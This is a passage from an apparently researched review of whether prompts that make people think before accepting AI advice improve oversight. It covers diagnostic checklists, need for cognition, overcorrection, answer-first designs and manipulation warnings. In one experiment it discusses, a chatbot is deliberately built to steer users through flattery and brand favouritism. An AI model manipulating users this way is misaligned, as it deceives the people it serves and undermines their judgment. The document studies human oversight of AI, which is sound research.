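Only the list that contained the right diagnosis clearly improved accuracy. Chance could easily have produced the drop in accuracy with the incomplete list, so the experiment does not establish that an incomplete list reduces accuracy. Students became about ten points more confident with a list, whether or not it contained the right diagnosis. An AI system that suggests possible faults in an output would give the overseer a similar list, with the same risk of false reassurance.

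The students who had only the prompt wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases but chose it in 53%, so in roughly one case in six they thought of the right answer and picked another. Asking them for more alternatives would not have solved this problem, because they needed to know how to choose among the ones they had.

Even a detailed list of features may not improve professionals' accuracy. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 31 paediatricians in the Balearic Islands to read ten children's ECGs with or without a checklist of ten warning signs for sudden cardiac death. The checklist gave exact thresholds and named the disease that each sign might indicate. Paediatricians with the checklist detected 72.5% of the abnormalities that signalled a risk, compared with 79.2% for those without it. They correctly cleared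 83.3% of the other recordings, compared with 79.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a checklist cannot make up for missing expertise, and reading a child's ECG requires skill in finding and measuring each sign.

Checklists also take time. In *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, people who used a diagnostic checklist did better than a comparison group in the first half of a test but not in the second. The researchers suspect that the effort of using the checklist offset its benefit.

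### Haste or missing knowledge?

Doctors and psychologists have long disagreed about why these interventions so often fail. One camp holds that most diagnostic errors happen because doctors jump to a conclusion without checking it against what they know. If so, a general prompt to slow down should help, especially when knowledgeable people face a misleading case. The other camp blames missing knowledge. On that view, general prompts should do little for anyone, while content lists should help people who don't know the facts listed.

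The best evidence for haste comes from experiments on availability bias, the tendency to favor whatever comes to mind most easily. Doctors misdiagnosed cases that resembled a disease they had recently encountered. Mamede and Schmidt report that when the doctors then used structured reflection, they became as accurate as they were on cases without the misleading resemblance. Reflection supplied no medical facts, so the doctors must already have had the necessary knowledge. An article in the trade outlet Health Imaging, *JAMA: Reflective reasoning hones diagnostic accuracy*, quoted the researchers behind one of these experiments, who took it as evidence of flaws in reasoning rather than knowledge.

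Researchers who stress knowledge say that simply giving doctors more time does not help. In two studies that Mamede and Schmidt describe, residents told to be quick were about as accurate as residents told to take their time and consider everything. Mamede and Schmidt reply that the slower group spent only about 20 seconds more on each case, too little for careful reflection. Doctors in these studies also spent longer on the cases they got wrong, but this is weak evidence against slow thinking, because people spend longer on cases they find hard.

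Studies of teaching provide better evidence. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, a 2020 review, reports that courses on reasoning and bias had little or no effect on trainees' accuracy, but that teaching doctors the features that distinguish similar-looking diseases protected them against bias. This makes the two explanations harder to separate, because if doctors who know the distinguishing features are less easily misled, then bias does the most damage when doctors lack that knowledge.

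Evidence from past mistakes is less reliable, whichever side it favours. O'Sullivan and Schofield cite work in which doctors blamed faulty thinking for up to 42% of their own errors in internal medicine. Sibbald and colleagues cite a review of patient records that found a lack of knowledge was the main cause of poor decisions in chronic lung disease. In both kinds of study, people review cases whose outcomes they may already know, which invites hindsight bias.

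Both camps also say structured reflection supports their view. The researchers who tested it against availability bias present it as a way to correct flawed reasoning, while Sibbald and colleagues class it as a way of mobilising knowledge. Its success doesn't show which camp is right, because it plausibly does both. It interrupts a doctor's first impression and has them re-examine the evidence using everything they know about the disease.

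### Does expertise decide who gains?

According to AHRQ, checklists are not ready for clinical use, and their benefits appear mainly in difficult cases and among junior clinicians. Some direct evidence supports the claim about difficulty, including the interaction that Mamede and colleagues tested. In an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues that AHRQ summarises, a list of possible diagnoses raised medical students' accuracy on difficult cases but lowered it on easy ones. Some of this change may have come from answering again, because no students reconsidered their answers without a list.

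The claim about junior clinicians is less secure. Sibbald and colleagues (2019) tested whether the effect of their checklists differed between 40 first-year residents and 21 experienced trainees, and found no significant difference. With only about seven experienced trainees in each condition, the test could have missed a large difference. They suggest that the checklists may still help novices, and cite their earlier study in which an ECG checklist helped readers at every level but helped novices more. Costa-Orvay and colleagues compared paediatricians by experience and, separately, by checklist use, so their results don't show whether experience changed the checklist's effect. They cite some research in which experts benefited most from checklists and some in which novices did.

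Most other claims about expertise rest on comparisons between separate studies. Residents in Brazil gained from reflecting on complex cases, while students in the experiment by Lambe and colleagues gained nothing from reflection, but the two groups also saw different cases and received different instructions. The difference in results could come from experience, the cases or the instructions. Experienced doctors can benefit from reflection. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, kidney specialists and residents both did better when they analysed their first ideas, though the most effective method of analysis varied with experience.

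One experiment may come closer to showing that reflection helps some people and harms others. Mamede and colleagues gave cases to residents and students, and reflecting on the complex ones helped the residents. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a study, apparently the same one, in which students did worse after reflecting. In their own account, Mamede and Schmidt say only that students failed to benefit when cases were far beyond them. Neither description includes a test of whether the effect differed between the groups, so the result justifies a larger experiment but is not yet evidence that reflection harms beginners.

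A large observational study of residents taking an American certification exam suggests something similar. Mamede and Schmidt report that high-ability residents did better on both easy and complex cases when they spent more time, whereas low-ability residents did better when they spent less. But nobody assigned the residents to think for longer. They may have spent more time on questions they didn't know the answer to, and would have got those wrong just as often by answering quickly.

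## Who benefits from being made to think before accepting AI advice?

Unlike the study of residents' exams, experiments on AI advice randomly assign people to interfaces that make them think first. Most also group people by motivation instead of ability, usually to test whether cognitive forcing does more for people who enjoy thinking hard than for people who would rather not.

### Liking to think and being good at it

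Besides "Thinking is not my idea of fun", the statements that measure need for cognition include "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and "I only think as hard as I have to." Respondents rate each statement, often from 1 to 5. Researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements, so strongly disagreeing with "Thinking is not my idea of fun" counts as 5, and then average all the ratings. A widely used version from 1984 has 18 statements. Experiments on AI usually use only four or six to save time, which makes each person's score less precise and real differences between people harder to detect.

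The score describes what people like doing, which is separate from what they can do. Someone can enjoy puzzles and still be bad at them. Cognitive reflection is a third trait, the tendency to stop and check an answer that comes to mind immediately. Psychologists measure it with trick questions. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Reaching it takes some willingness to check and some arithmetic, so these questions measure motivation and ability together.

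People who score high on need for cognition could benefit either more or less than others from being made to think. They look for more information and process it more deeply, according to research on advertising, health communication and web use summarised in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They might therefore make better use of an enforced pause. But they might also have checked the advice without one, in which case the pause should help people with lower scores more.

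### An experiment with meals

Buçinca and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind for cognitive forcing with AI advice. They recruited 260 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They dropped 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't in the picture and 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report, which left 199.

Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. Someone guessing would get the first choice right about one time in ten and both right about one time in a hundred.

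The "AI" was a script that answered three quarters of the questions correctly. On the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the second-largest source. For example, it might miss the rice on a plate of curry and suggest replacing the carrots. Anyone who looked at the picture and thought about it had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

In the three forcing designs described earlier, people answered first, waited 30 seconds or clicked a button to see the AI's suggestion. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion immediately, with an explanation that listed how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In the sixth condition, people worked without AI. Each participant used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

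| Average accuracy | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

On questions that the AI got wrong, people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people shown its suggestion with a simple explanation found it only 8% of the time. Forcing people to think first recovered a little under half of that loss. It also reduced overreliance, as people followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, down from 64%. Across all questions, however, people did no better with forcing than with simple explanations.

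The paper's abstract describes a trade-off in which the most effective designs got the worst ratings. The evidence for this is a little weaker than the abstract implies. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64), but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system again were small enough to be due to chance. The stronger evidence is a correlation across ratings. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with systems they trusted and liked less.

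### What happened to people low in need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues then split participants at the median need-for-cognition score and repeated the comparison in each half. They did this to check for intervention-generated inequality, treating the high-scoring half as the already advantaged group.

| Simple explanations → cognitive forcing | High half | Low half |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
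| Both choices right, AI wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Wrong suggestion followed (ingredient to remove) | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 44% → 43% | 25% → 21% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing helped the low half, though less than the high half. The low half's accuracy in spotting the right ingredient rose by a statistically significant 17 percentage points, compared with 21 in the high half. Their share of fully correct answers rose by only 3 points, which was not significant, compared with 9 in the high half. The only hint of harm is the drop from 25% to 21% on all questions, which could easily be due to chance.

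So this experiment does not show that forcing helped one half and harmed the other, nor does it firmly establish that one half gained more. Buçinca and colleagues tested each half separately and found more significant effects in the high half, but an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two effects are about the same size. They did not report a test of the difference itself. A rough calculation from their figures gives a difference of 6 points in fully correct answers (95% interval about −2 to 14) and 4 points in spotting the right ingredient (about −11 to 19). These data are compatible with forcing having helped both halves equally.

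If the low half did fall behind, it did so mainly after spotting the error. With forcing, the two halves spotted the right ingredient about equally often when the AI was wrong (29% and 26%). After spotting it, the high half reached a fully correct answer in roughly four cases out of ten, and the low half in fewer than one in four. An overseer who only has to reject bad output might gain from forcing whatever their need for cognition, while one who also has to correct it might need more help. This is a guess based on small percentages, but it would be easy to test.

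The measurement has two problems. Participants filled in the four-item questionnaire after their first block of questions, so an irritating design could have changed how much they said they enjoyed thinking. High scorers also did much better on the task overall, getting 44% of answers fully right across the AI designs, compared with 23% for low scorers. They may have been more motivated, but they may also have known more about food or concentrated harder on a job that paid $2.50. Without separate measures of knowledge and attention, nobody can tell which of these made the difference.

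Although forcing raises a worry about inequality, most of the gap in performance was there without it. Across all questions, the high half was 19 points ahead with simple explanations and 22 points ahead with forcing.

Forcing was unpopular mainly with the people who gained most from it. The high half trusted the forcing designs less than the simple ones (3.56 against 3.89) and wanted to use them less (3.44 against 3.75). The low half rated the two kinds of design about the same. If an organisation drops a forcing step because of complaints, those complaints may have come from the overseers the step helped most.

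### Later experiments

Two later experiments seem to support the idea that people high in need for cognition benefit more. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested a subtler kind of forcing, a partial explanation that left people to complete some of the reasoning themselves. People received a suggested solution with a partial explanation, a full one or none. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, and people high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations.

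But full explanations reduced overreliance more than partial ones did, so making people do some of the work was not the best option. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people who saw a complete explanation at once followed most of the wrong suggestions. The difference may come from the tasks. A person who can see a whole proposed path can add up its lengths in a few seconds, but can't tell from a list of carbohydrate savings that the AI has overlooked the rice. In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in all, explanations reduced overreliance only when using them to check an answer took less effort than solving the problem alone, which fits this account.

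That summary comes from *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), which also describes an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*. In it, 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with the help of biased AI recommendations. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations produced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. This is the result closest to high-stakes oversight, and it is discouraging about forcing in general. It doesn't show that forcing harmed the low group, though, because the interventions could have failed "particularly" there by making that group worse, by having no effect on it, or by helping other people a little. The outcome was also bias, not accuracy.

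Other experiments found no role for the trait. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people approve or reject loan applications. Participants filled in a six-item questionnaire, practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided on eight more without it. Some worked without AI, while the rest saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83%, either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. The AI was right on only five of the final eight applications.

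People above and below the median need-for-cognition score were about equally accurate when they had explanations. The 95% interval for the high half's odds of a correct decision runs from about 15% lower to 25% higher than the low half's, so a gap as large as the one in the meal experiment would have been obvious.

Cau and Spano suggest that differences between high and low scorers may fade as tasks get harder. Another possible reason is that they excluded anyone who failed any of five attention checks, which may have removed the careless low scorers who would have pulled the average down. In any case, their result doesn't show who benefits from being forced to think, because none of their designs made people stop and think. They also tested whether high scorers did better with explanations, not whether explanations changed high scorers' accuracy more than low scorers'.

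The earlier studies that Cau and Spano review also had mixed results. Millecamp and colleagues found in 2019 that explanations of music recommendations made people low in need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people high in it less confident. This reversal was in confidence, not accuracy. A year later, the same researchers found no effect of the trait on how people perceived explanations. The results may have differed because people had to open the explanations themselves in the first experiment, while the explanations were always visible in the second. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence that need for cognition changed the effect of explanations on overreliance when people solved hard mazes with an AI.

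Ghosh and colleagues came closest to the right test. Before 214 people reviewed the AI's writing plans, the researchers measured their need for cognition and several other traits, including actively open-minded thinking (the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view). They then checked whether letting the effect of the questions vary with these traits better explained who judged the plans correctly. It didn't (p = 0.27). But they tested several traits at once, with only 45 to 60 people in each condition, so they could have missed a moderate effect of need for cognition alone.

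The average effect of the questions is hard to interpret. People asked about the AI's assumptions overlooked the fewest seeded errors, and people asked "what if" a step failed overlooked the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". In the raw figures, the assumptions group was also the most accurate overall, followed by the group that got both questions, the "Proceed" group and the "what if" group.

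A statistical model in the paper's appendix, which adjusts for tasks and traits, ranks the four groups in the opposite order from the raw figures. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the comparison group, which would be a serious backfire. The model also shows people being more accurate on plans with seeded errors, although the raw figures show them being less accurate. The researchers most likely coded the outcome the wrong way round, so that the model predicts mistakes instead of correct judgments. The 33% would then be an error rate, and the assumptions question would have helped. Until somebody checks the coding, this experiment is poor evidence of either harm or benefit. Such an error would not affect the test of traits, because reversing the outcome does not change how well this kind of model fits.

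Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested forcing, but did not measure need for cognition. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a response, people followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. Requiring a response therefore added no detectable benefit and may have cancelled some of the warning's effect.

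### What has replicated

The table compares the main tests of need for cognition. Dashes mark details missing from the summaries of two of the experiments.

| Experiment | When the trait was measured | Result by need for cognition | Difference in effect tested? | Did any group get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | After the first block | Larger gains in the high half when the AI was wrong | No, each half tested separately | Not significantly |
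| Vejandla and colleagues, psychiatric risk | – | Forcing failed, particularly among low scorers | – | – |
| De Jong and colleagues, paths and spelling | – | High scorers benefited more from explanations | – | – |
| Cau and Spano, loans | Before the task | No difference in accuracy | No, only overall accuracy compared | Not reported by group |
| Ghosh and colleagues, AI plans | Before the task | No detectable difference | Yes, jointly with other traits | Not reported by group |

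None of this evidence shows that cognitive forcing makes people low in need for cognition less accurate. At most, several experiments suggest that people high in the trait tend to gain more, and even that is uncertain. The meal experiment has no test of the difference, de Jong and colleagues' result concerns explanations in general, and Ghosh and colleagues' joint test found nothing. Testing the difference properly would take far more people than any of these experiments had. Yet researchers already cite the unequal gain as an established finding. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, for example, does so to explain its focus on the trait.

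Researchers also make replication harder when they split a sample at its own median. A "high" scorer in one experiment could then be a "low" scorer in another, and someone just above the median counts the same as someone at the top. Analysing the full range of scores, as Ghosh and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

The average benefit of forcing people to think before accepting AI advice varies between settings. There was a clear benefit when the AI gave wrong advice about meals, no benefit in psychiatric risk decisions, and no detectable benefit when forcing was added to warnings about a manipulative chatbot. A trait that predicts who benefits in one setting may not do so in a setting where forcing has no effect on average.

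### Do prompts fail the people who rely on AI most?

A recurring worry in this research is that people who dislike mental effort may be both the quickest to accept an AI's suggestions and the least likely to act on a prompt to think. If so, making overseers think first would be least helpful to those who make the most mistakes.

The meal experiment casts doubt on the first half of this. With simple explanations, the high half followed 77% of the AI's wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, and the low half followed 50%. The low half more often chose a different wrong ingredient (38% against 16%) and weren't better at spotting the error. The averages imply that when the AI was right, the low half chose the right ingredient on somewhat under 60% of questions and the high half on about 85%. The low half seem to have used the advice less whether it was good or bad, perhaps because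 they paid less attention to it.

Forcing reduced overreliance by 20 percentage points in the high half and 13 in the low half. But the high half started from a higher rate, so each group's overreliance fell by about a quarter. Keen thinkers may seem to have benefited more partly because they had more overreliance to reduce.

Trust may predict overreliance on AI better than need for cognition does. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted the system more also followed more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove. In the chatbot experiment, people with more trust in AI followed more of the steered recommendations, but the correlation was 0.22, so trust accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Decision-making habits may also matter. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), 810 people sorted statements about food into facts and myths for an imagined pamphlet on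 children's health, and could ask ChatGPT for its verdict. How they used it depended on how they usually made decisions. None of these findings shows whether making people think first works less well for those who trust AI more or who habitually hand decisions over.

Designers who want to protect such people could make the forcing stronger or the checking easier. Buçinca and colleagues favour stricter steps for people with little motivation to think, and point out that the low-scoring half did not mind the forcing designs. But they did not try a stricter version, and assigning prompts by personality score raises its own problems. De Jong and colleagues' full explanations suggest making checking easier. If an overseer can check an answer in a few seconds, it matters less whether they enjoy thinking. For the lease, the AI's answer might appear beside the clause that sets the notice period and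 any later clause that refers to it.

Researchers could test the worry directly by measuring how much each overseer relies on the AI. They would run a practice round with seeded errors, count the wrong outputs each overseer accepts, and then randomly assign overseers at every level of reliance to work with or without a forcing step. Only comparing heavy reliers before and after the forcing step would be misleading, because people selected for an unusually bad practice round tend to do better in the next one anyway.

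## Why would a prompt to think make someone's judgment worse?

People who rely heavily on the AI may ignore a forcing step and get no benefit from it, but the step could also worsen the judgment of people who take it seriously. An overseer who struggles to find objections may take that as evidence that the AI is right, and one who lacks the relevant knowledge may not be able to tell a sound objection from a poor one. Researchers have suggested several other explanations. Each explanation predicts harm to different people, so the differences matter when choosing a prompt.

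### Correcting for a bias that is not there

Suppose the property firm warns all its reviewers that people trust AI too much. The warning may help a reviewer who does. But a reviewer who already weighs the AI's answers sensibly may assume the warning applies to them too and start rejecting good answers to compensate, which psychologists call overcorrection.

The psychologists Wilson and Brekke reviewed research on such warnings in 1994, in passages that Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) reproduces. When people were made aware of a possible influence on their judgment, they sometimes corrected for it fully, sometimes corrected too little or not at all, and sometimes corrected too far. One example is priming, in which an idea fresh in someone's mind affects their next judgment. People who have just been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. But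 when they realised that an arbitrary event had made them think about kindness, they often rated the stranger as less kind than normal.

The flexible correction model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and Duane Wegener developed, offers a reason for such mixed results. To correct a bias, a person has to look for one, find a possible source, form a theory of which way it pushes and how hard, and then be willing and able to adjust. The size of the adjustment depends on the theory, which may be wrong. If the person's judgment is otherwise accurate and they adjust by exactly as much as they think they should,

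error after correcting = actual bias − believed bias.

Someone who corrects for a bias they believe is more than twice its real size ends up further from the truth than before. If they have no bias, any correction makes their judgment worse. The model therefore predicts harm to people who are less biased than they think.

Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, tested this on 56 students at Ohio State University. The students read a speech arguing that seniors should have to pass a set of exams to graduate. In an accompanying interview, the speaker either praised Ohio State students or compared them unfavourably with students at the rival University of Michigan. Some students read that the exams might start the following year, which gave them good reason to read carefully. The others read that the exams were ten years away, and had to keep a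 seven-digit number in mind as they read. Just before giving their opinions, half of the students read an instruction not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them.

| Average support for the exams (−16 to +16) | Liked speaker | Disliked speaker |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction, distracted readers | 12.14 | 6.00 |
| No instruction, careful readers | 9.00 | 8.43 |
| Told to be unbiased, all readers | 9.29 | 11.64 |

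Without the instruction, the speaker's manners strongly influenced distracted readers and barely affected careful ones. The instruction changed opinions by a similar amount in both groups. Careful readers, who had little bias to remove, ended up favouring the exams more when the disliked speaker had proposed them.

The experiment was small, with about seven students in each of its eight conditions. The instruction reliably changed the speaker's influence, but the paper reports no separate test of whether the disliked speaker had more influence than the liked one. A rough calculation from the reported statistics puts the disliked speaker's lead at 2.35 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 6, so it may be chance. The result suggests that an instruction can create a bias, but it doesn't show that the instruction makes people less accurate, because there is no correct opinion about exams.

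In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 120 students read either strong or weak arguments for the exams. Telling them to ignore the speaker removed the speaker's influence, but it didn't make them any better at distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones. They had adjusted their verdicts without examining the speech more closely. The instruction came after they had finished reading, so an earlier one might have worked differently. But many debiasing prompts also reach overseers after they have read the AI's output and just before they decide.

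Some people won't correct for a bias even when told to. Partway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team, and Petty and colleagues analysed the later sessions separately. Students in those sessions made less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, who had worked at Michigan, and the instruction had no effect on them. An overseer who thinks their hostility to AI is justified might likewise ignore a warning about excessive suspicion.

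People may also overcorrect when they have to discard information. *Overcorrection* describes an experiment in which participants compared two job candidates. Both had two positive letters of recommendation, but the second also had a negative letter that turned out to be irrelevant. Participants rated the second candidate higher, although the usable evidence was identical. If overseers behave the same way, an AI answer could look better after a false alarm than if nobody had questioned it.

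### Defending a first answer, or giving it up

Making people answer before they see the AI's suggestion is supposed to keep their judgment independent. But they may then defend whatever they said. A reviewer who has already typed "one month" may look for reasons to keep that answer when the AI's suggestion is three months.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) reports a radiology study that fits this worry. Participants who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

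Whether such stubbornness does harm depends on how accurate the person is compared with the AI. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the person's accuracy is *p* and the AI's is *a*, the probability that the person is right is

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*)],

which is above one half only if *p* is greater than *a*. A reader who is right 70% of the time would be right in only about 21% of disagreements with an AI that is 90% accurate. With an AI that is 50% accurate, the same reader would be right in 70% of them. Commitment to a first answer therefore predicts a sign reversal, with gains for people who are more accurate than the AI and losses for people who are less accurate.

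A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 appears at first to show such harm (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). The researchers recruited 48 people whom they call physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI whose answers the researchers had set in advance. Participants read that the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier testing. During the trial, its accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and 0% in the following sets of ten. In the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

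Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers expected the second group to override more of the AI's mistakes. Over the whole trial, the two groups were about equally accurate, but their accuracy changed differently as the AI got worse (p = 0.037). In the last block, the answer-first group got 52.1% of recordings right, compared with 64.6% for the AI-first group.

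The paper reports no separate test of that last gap. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval from 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. So answering first may have backfired in the last block, but chance could also explain the gap.

In the last block, the answer-first group must, on balance, have given up right answers to follow the AI. Their final answers in that block were less accurate than their unaided ones, which did not get significantly worse over the four blocks. Defending wrong first answers can't explain the low score. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so anyone whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the AI and had nothing to defend. People who disagreed with the AI would have stayed right by keeping their first answer.

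Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. People in the answer-first group became less sure of their first answers, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. They may have blamed themselves when they disagreed with a system that was supposedly 96% accurate. Only six of the 48 participants later mentioned, without being asked, that the AI had become less reliable.

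The researchers call this explanation tentative, and it doesn't explain why the answer-first group gave in more often than the AI-first group, which faced the same wrong answers. Perhaps recording their own answer first made every disagreement with the AI obvious. People who listen with the AI's answer already in mind may hear what they expect to hear, but they may also get fewer reminders that the AI disagrees with them.

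If self-doubt was the cause, the people at risk are those with sound judgment but little confidence in it. The trial doesn't show whether they fared worst. Its conclusions stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for experience and self-rated skill, but this doesn't test whether the effect of answering first varied with either. The design was also extreme, since few overseers will work with an AI that is wrong every time. Every participant saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline.

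### The cost of having to reply

Writing a reply uses attention that an overseer could have spent on the output. The chatbot experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues is the most direct comparison of a warning with and without this extra work. It had five groups of 30 participants. Two groups read about manipulative tactics before they began, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups saw a warning whenever a separate program detected manipulation in the conversation. The warning named the suspected tactic and asked a question to prompt reflection, which one group could dismiss and the other had to answer by typing a response before continuing.

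| Group | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning, reply optional | 53.7% |
| Warning, reply required | 63.0% |

Only the warning with an optional reply differed significantly from no help (p = 0.004 after adjusting for the number of comparisons). One of its clearest effects was on a hotel choice in which the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more than its neighbour and had worse ratings. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the warning.

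In the published averages, people who had to reply followed steered recommendations 9.3 percentage points more often than people who saw the dismissable warning, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 20. Even if that difference is real, it isn't a backfire in the sense used here, because people who had to reply still followed fewer steered recommendations than people with no help.

The researchers suggest that a brief warning can change behaviour without demanding much attention, while writing a reply takes attention away from reading the chatbot's message. People with less attention to spare may then go by surface features, such as how warmly the chatbot describes a hotel. This is plausible given how often people were prompted to write. The detection program produced more false alarms than missed manipulations. Judging from its average error rates, people in the reply group saw about 13 warnings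 in 28 messages, nearly four of them for messages in which the researchers had planned no manipulation.

The researchers did not measure attention, mental load or how carefully anyone thought, so this explanation is a hypothesis. The results could also be explained by irritation, or by participants learning to type a single word and move on, since the interface accepted replies of any length. If attention is the problem, a required reply should do the most harm to people who are tired or multitasking, and the harm should grow over a long session.

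Poonsiriwong and colleagues also mention rationalisation, in which people who are asked to reflect write a defence of the choice they were already leaning towards. When the chatbot favoured a brand, people who had to reply were the most likely to take its suggestion, and none of them flagged the message as manipulative. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and they call the explanation untested.

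Rationalisation and lost attention would harm different people. Rationalisation would probably harm overseers who already favour the AI's answer and are good at arguing for it, and it could affect even a rested person at the very first prompt. If people mostly replied to the prompts with reasons to accept the chatbot's suggestion, and then accepted it, rationalisation would become a more likely explanation. If they replied with sensible doubts but still missed the manipulation in later messages, lost attention would be a better explanation.

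Extra work can also distort judgment when an interface requires it for only one choice. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) compared ways for people to review AI suggestions while labelling data. Requiring people to correct the AI errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. They could avoid the work by flagging fewer errors. Overseers would face the same temptation if they were prompted to justify rejections but could accept an output with one click.

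The extra work would presumably harm people in a hurry more than people determined to be thorough. *Bias in the Loop* also reports that people sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who favoured automation, but that doesn't show that the extra work affected sceptics less.

### Correcting errors in only one direction

An overseer's expectations about AI can also determine which of its errors they correct. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that had been scored 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which of the student's five answers were correct. The score was too harsh for some teachers' exercise, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others', which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the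 score to either a colleague or an AI system, and each teacher then gave their own score.

When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their own scores were an average of 1.58 points from the fair score, compared with 1.38 for teachers who thought a colleague had graded the work. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, the estimated difference was 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error in the colleague group.

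When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference (an estimated −0.11 points, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41). The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, but the researchers report a significant difference between the two cases when they analyse them together.

Teachers saw an AI label, not a prompt to think harder, so this is only indirect evidence about prompts. It is most useful alongside the flexible correction model, in which people adjust their judgments according to their beliefs about the direction and size of a bias. A teacher who assumes that machines are strict but accurate has little reason to raise a low score from one. If an overseer expects AI to be too generous, a prompt to look for mistakes might lead them to search for undeserved credit and overlook undeserved penalties. Such a prompt would do the most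 harm when the AI's errors are in the opposite direction from the one the overseer expects.

The reason the teachers deferred to harsh AI scores is less clear than the paper suggests. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent. But they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and a teacher who had left a score unchanged might call the grader competent to justify that decision. The explanation also conflicts with their finding that teachers, on average, rated the supposed human grader as more able than the AI, even when the score was too harsh.

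The label's effect on harsh scores was significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was small and not significant among teachers who were older, had only a first degree, taught science or felt less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences because some of the confidence intervals overlap. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that people who are comfortable with technology are better at catching its errors.

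### Which explanations have researchers measured?

Most of these experiments measured what people decided and inferred why.

| Explanation | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Overcorrection | Changes in opinion after an instruction to be unbiased, and reported effort to ignore the speaker | How biased people believed they were |
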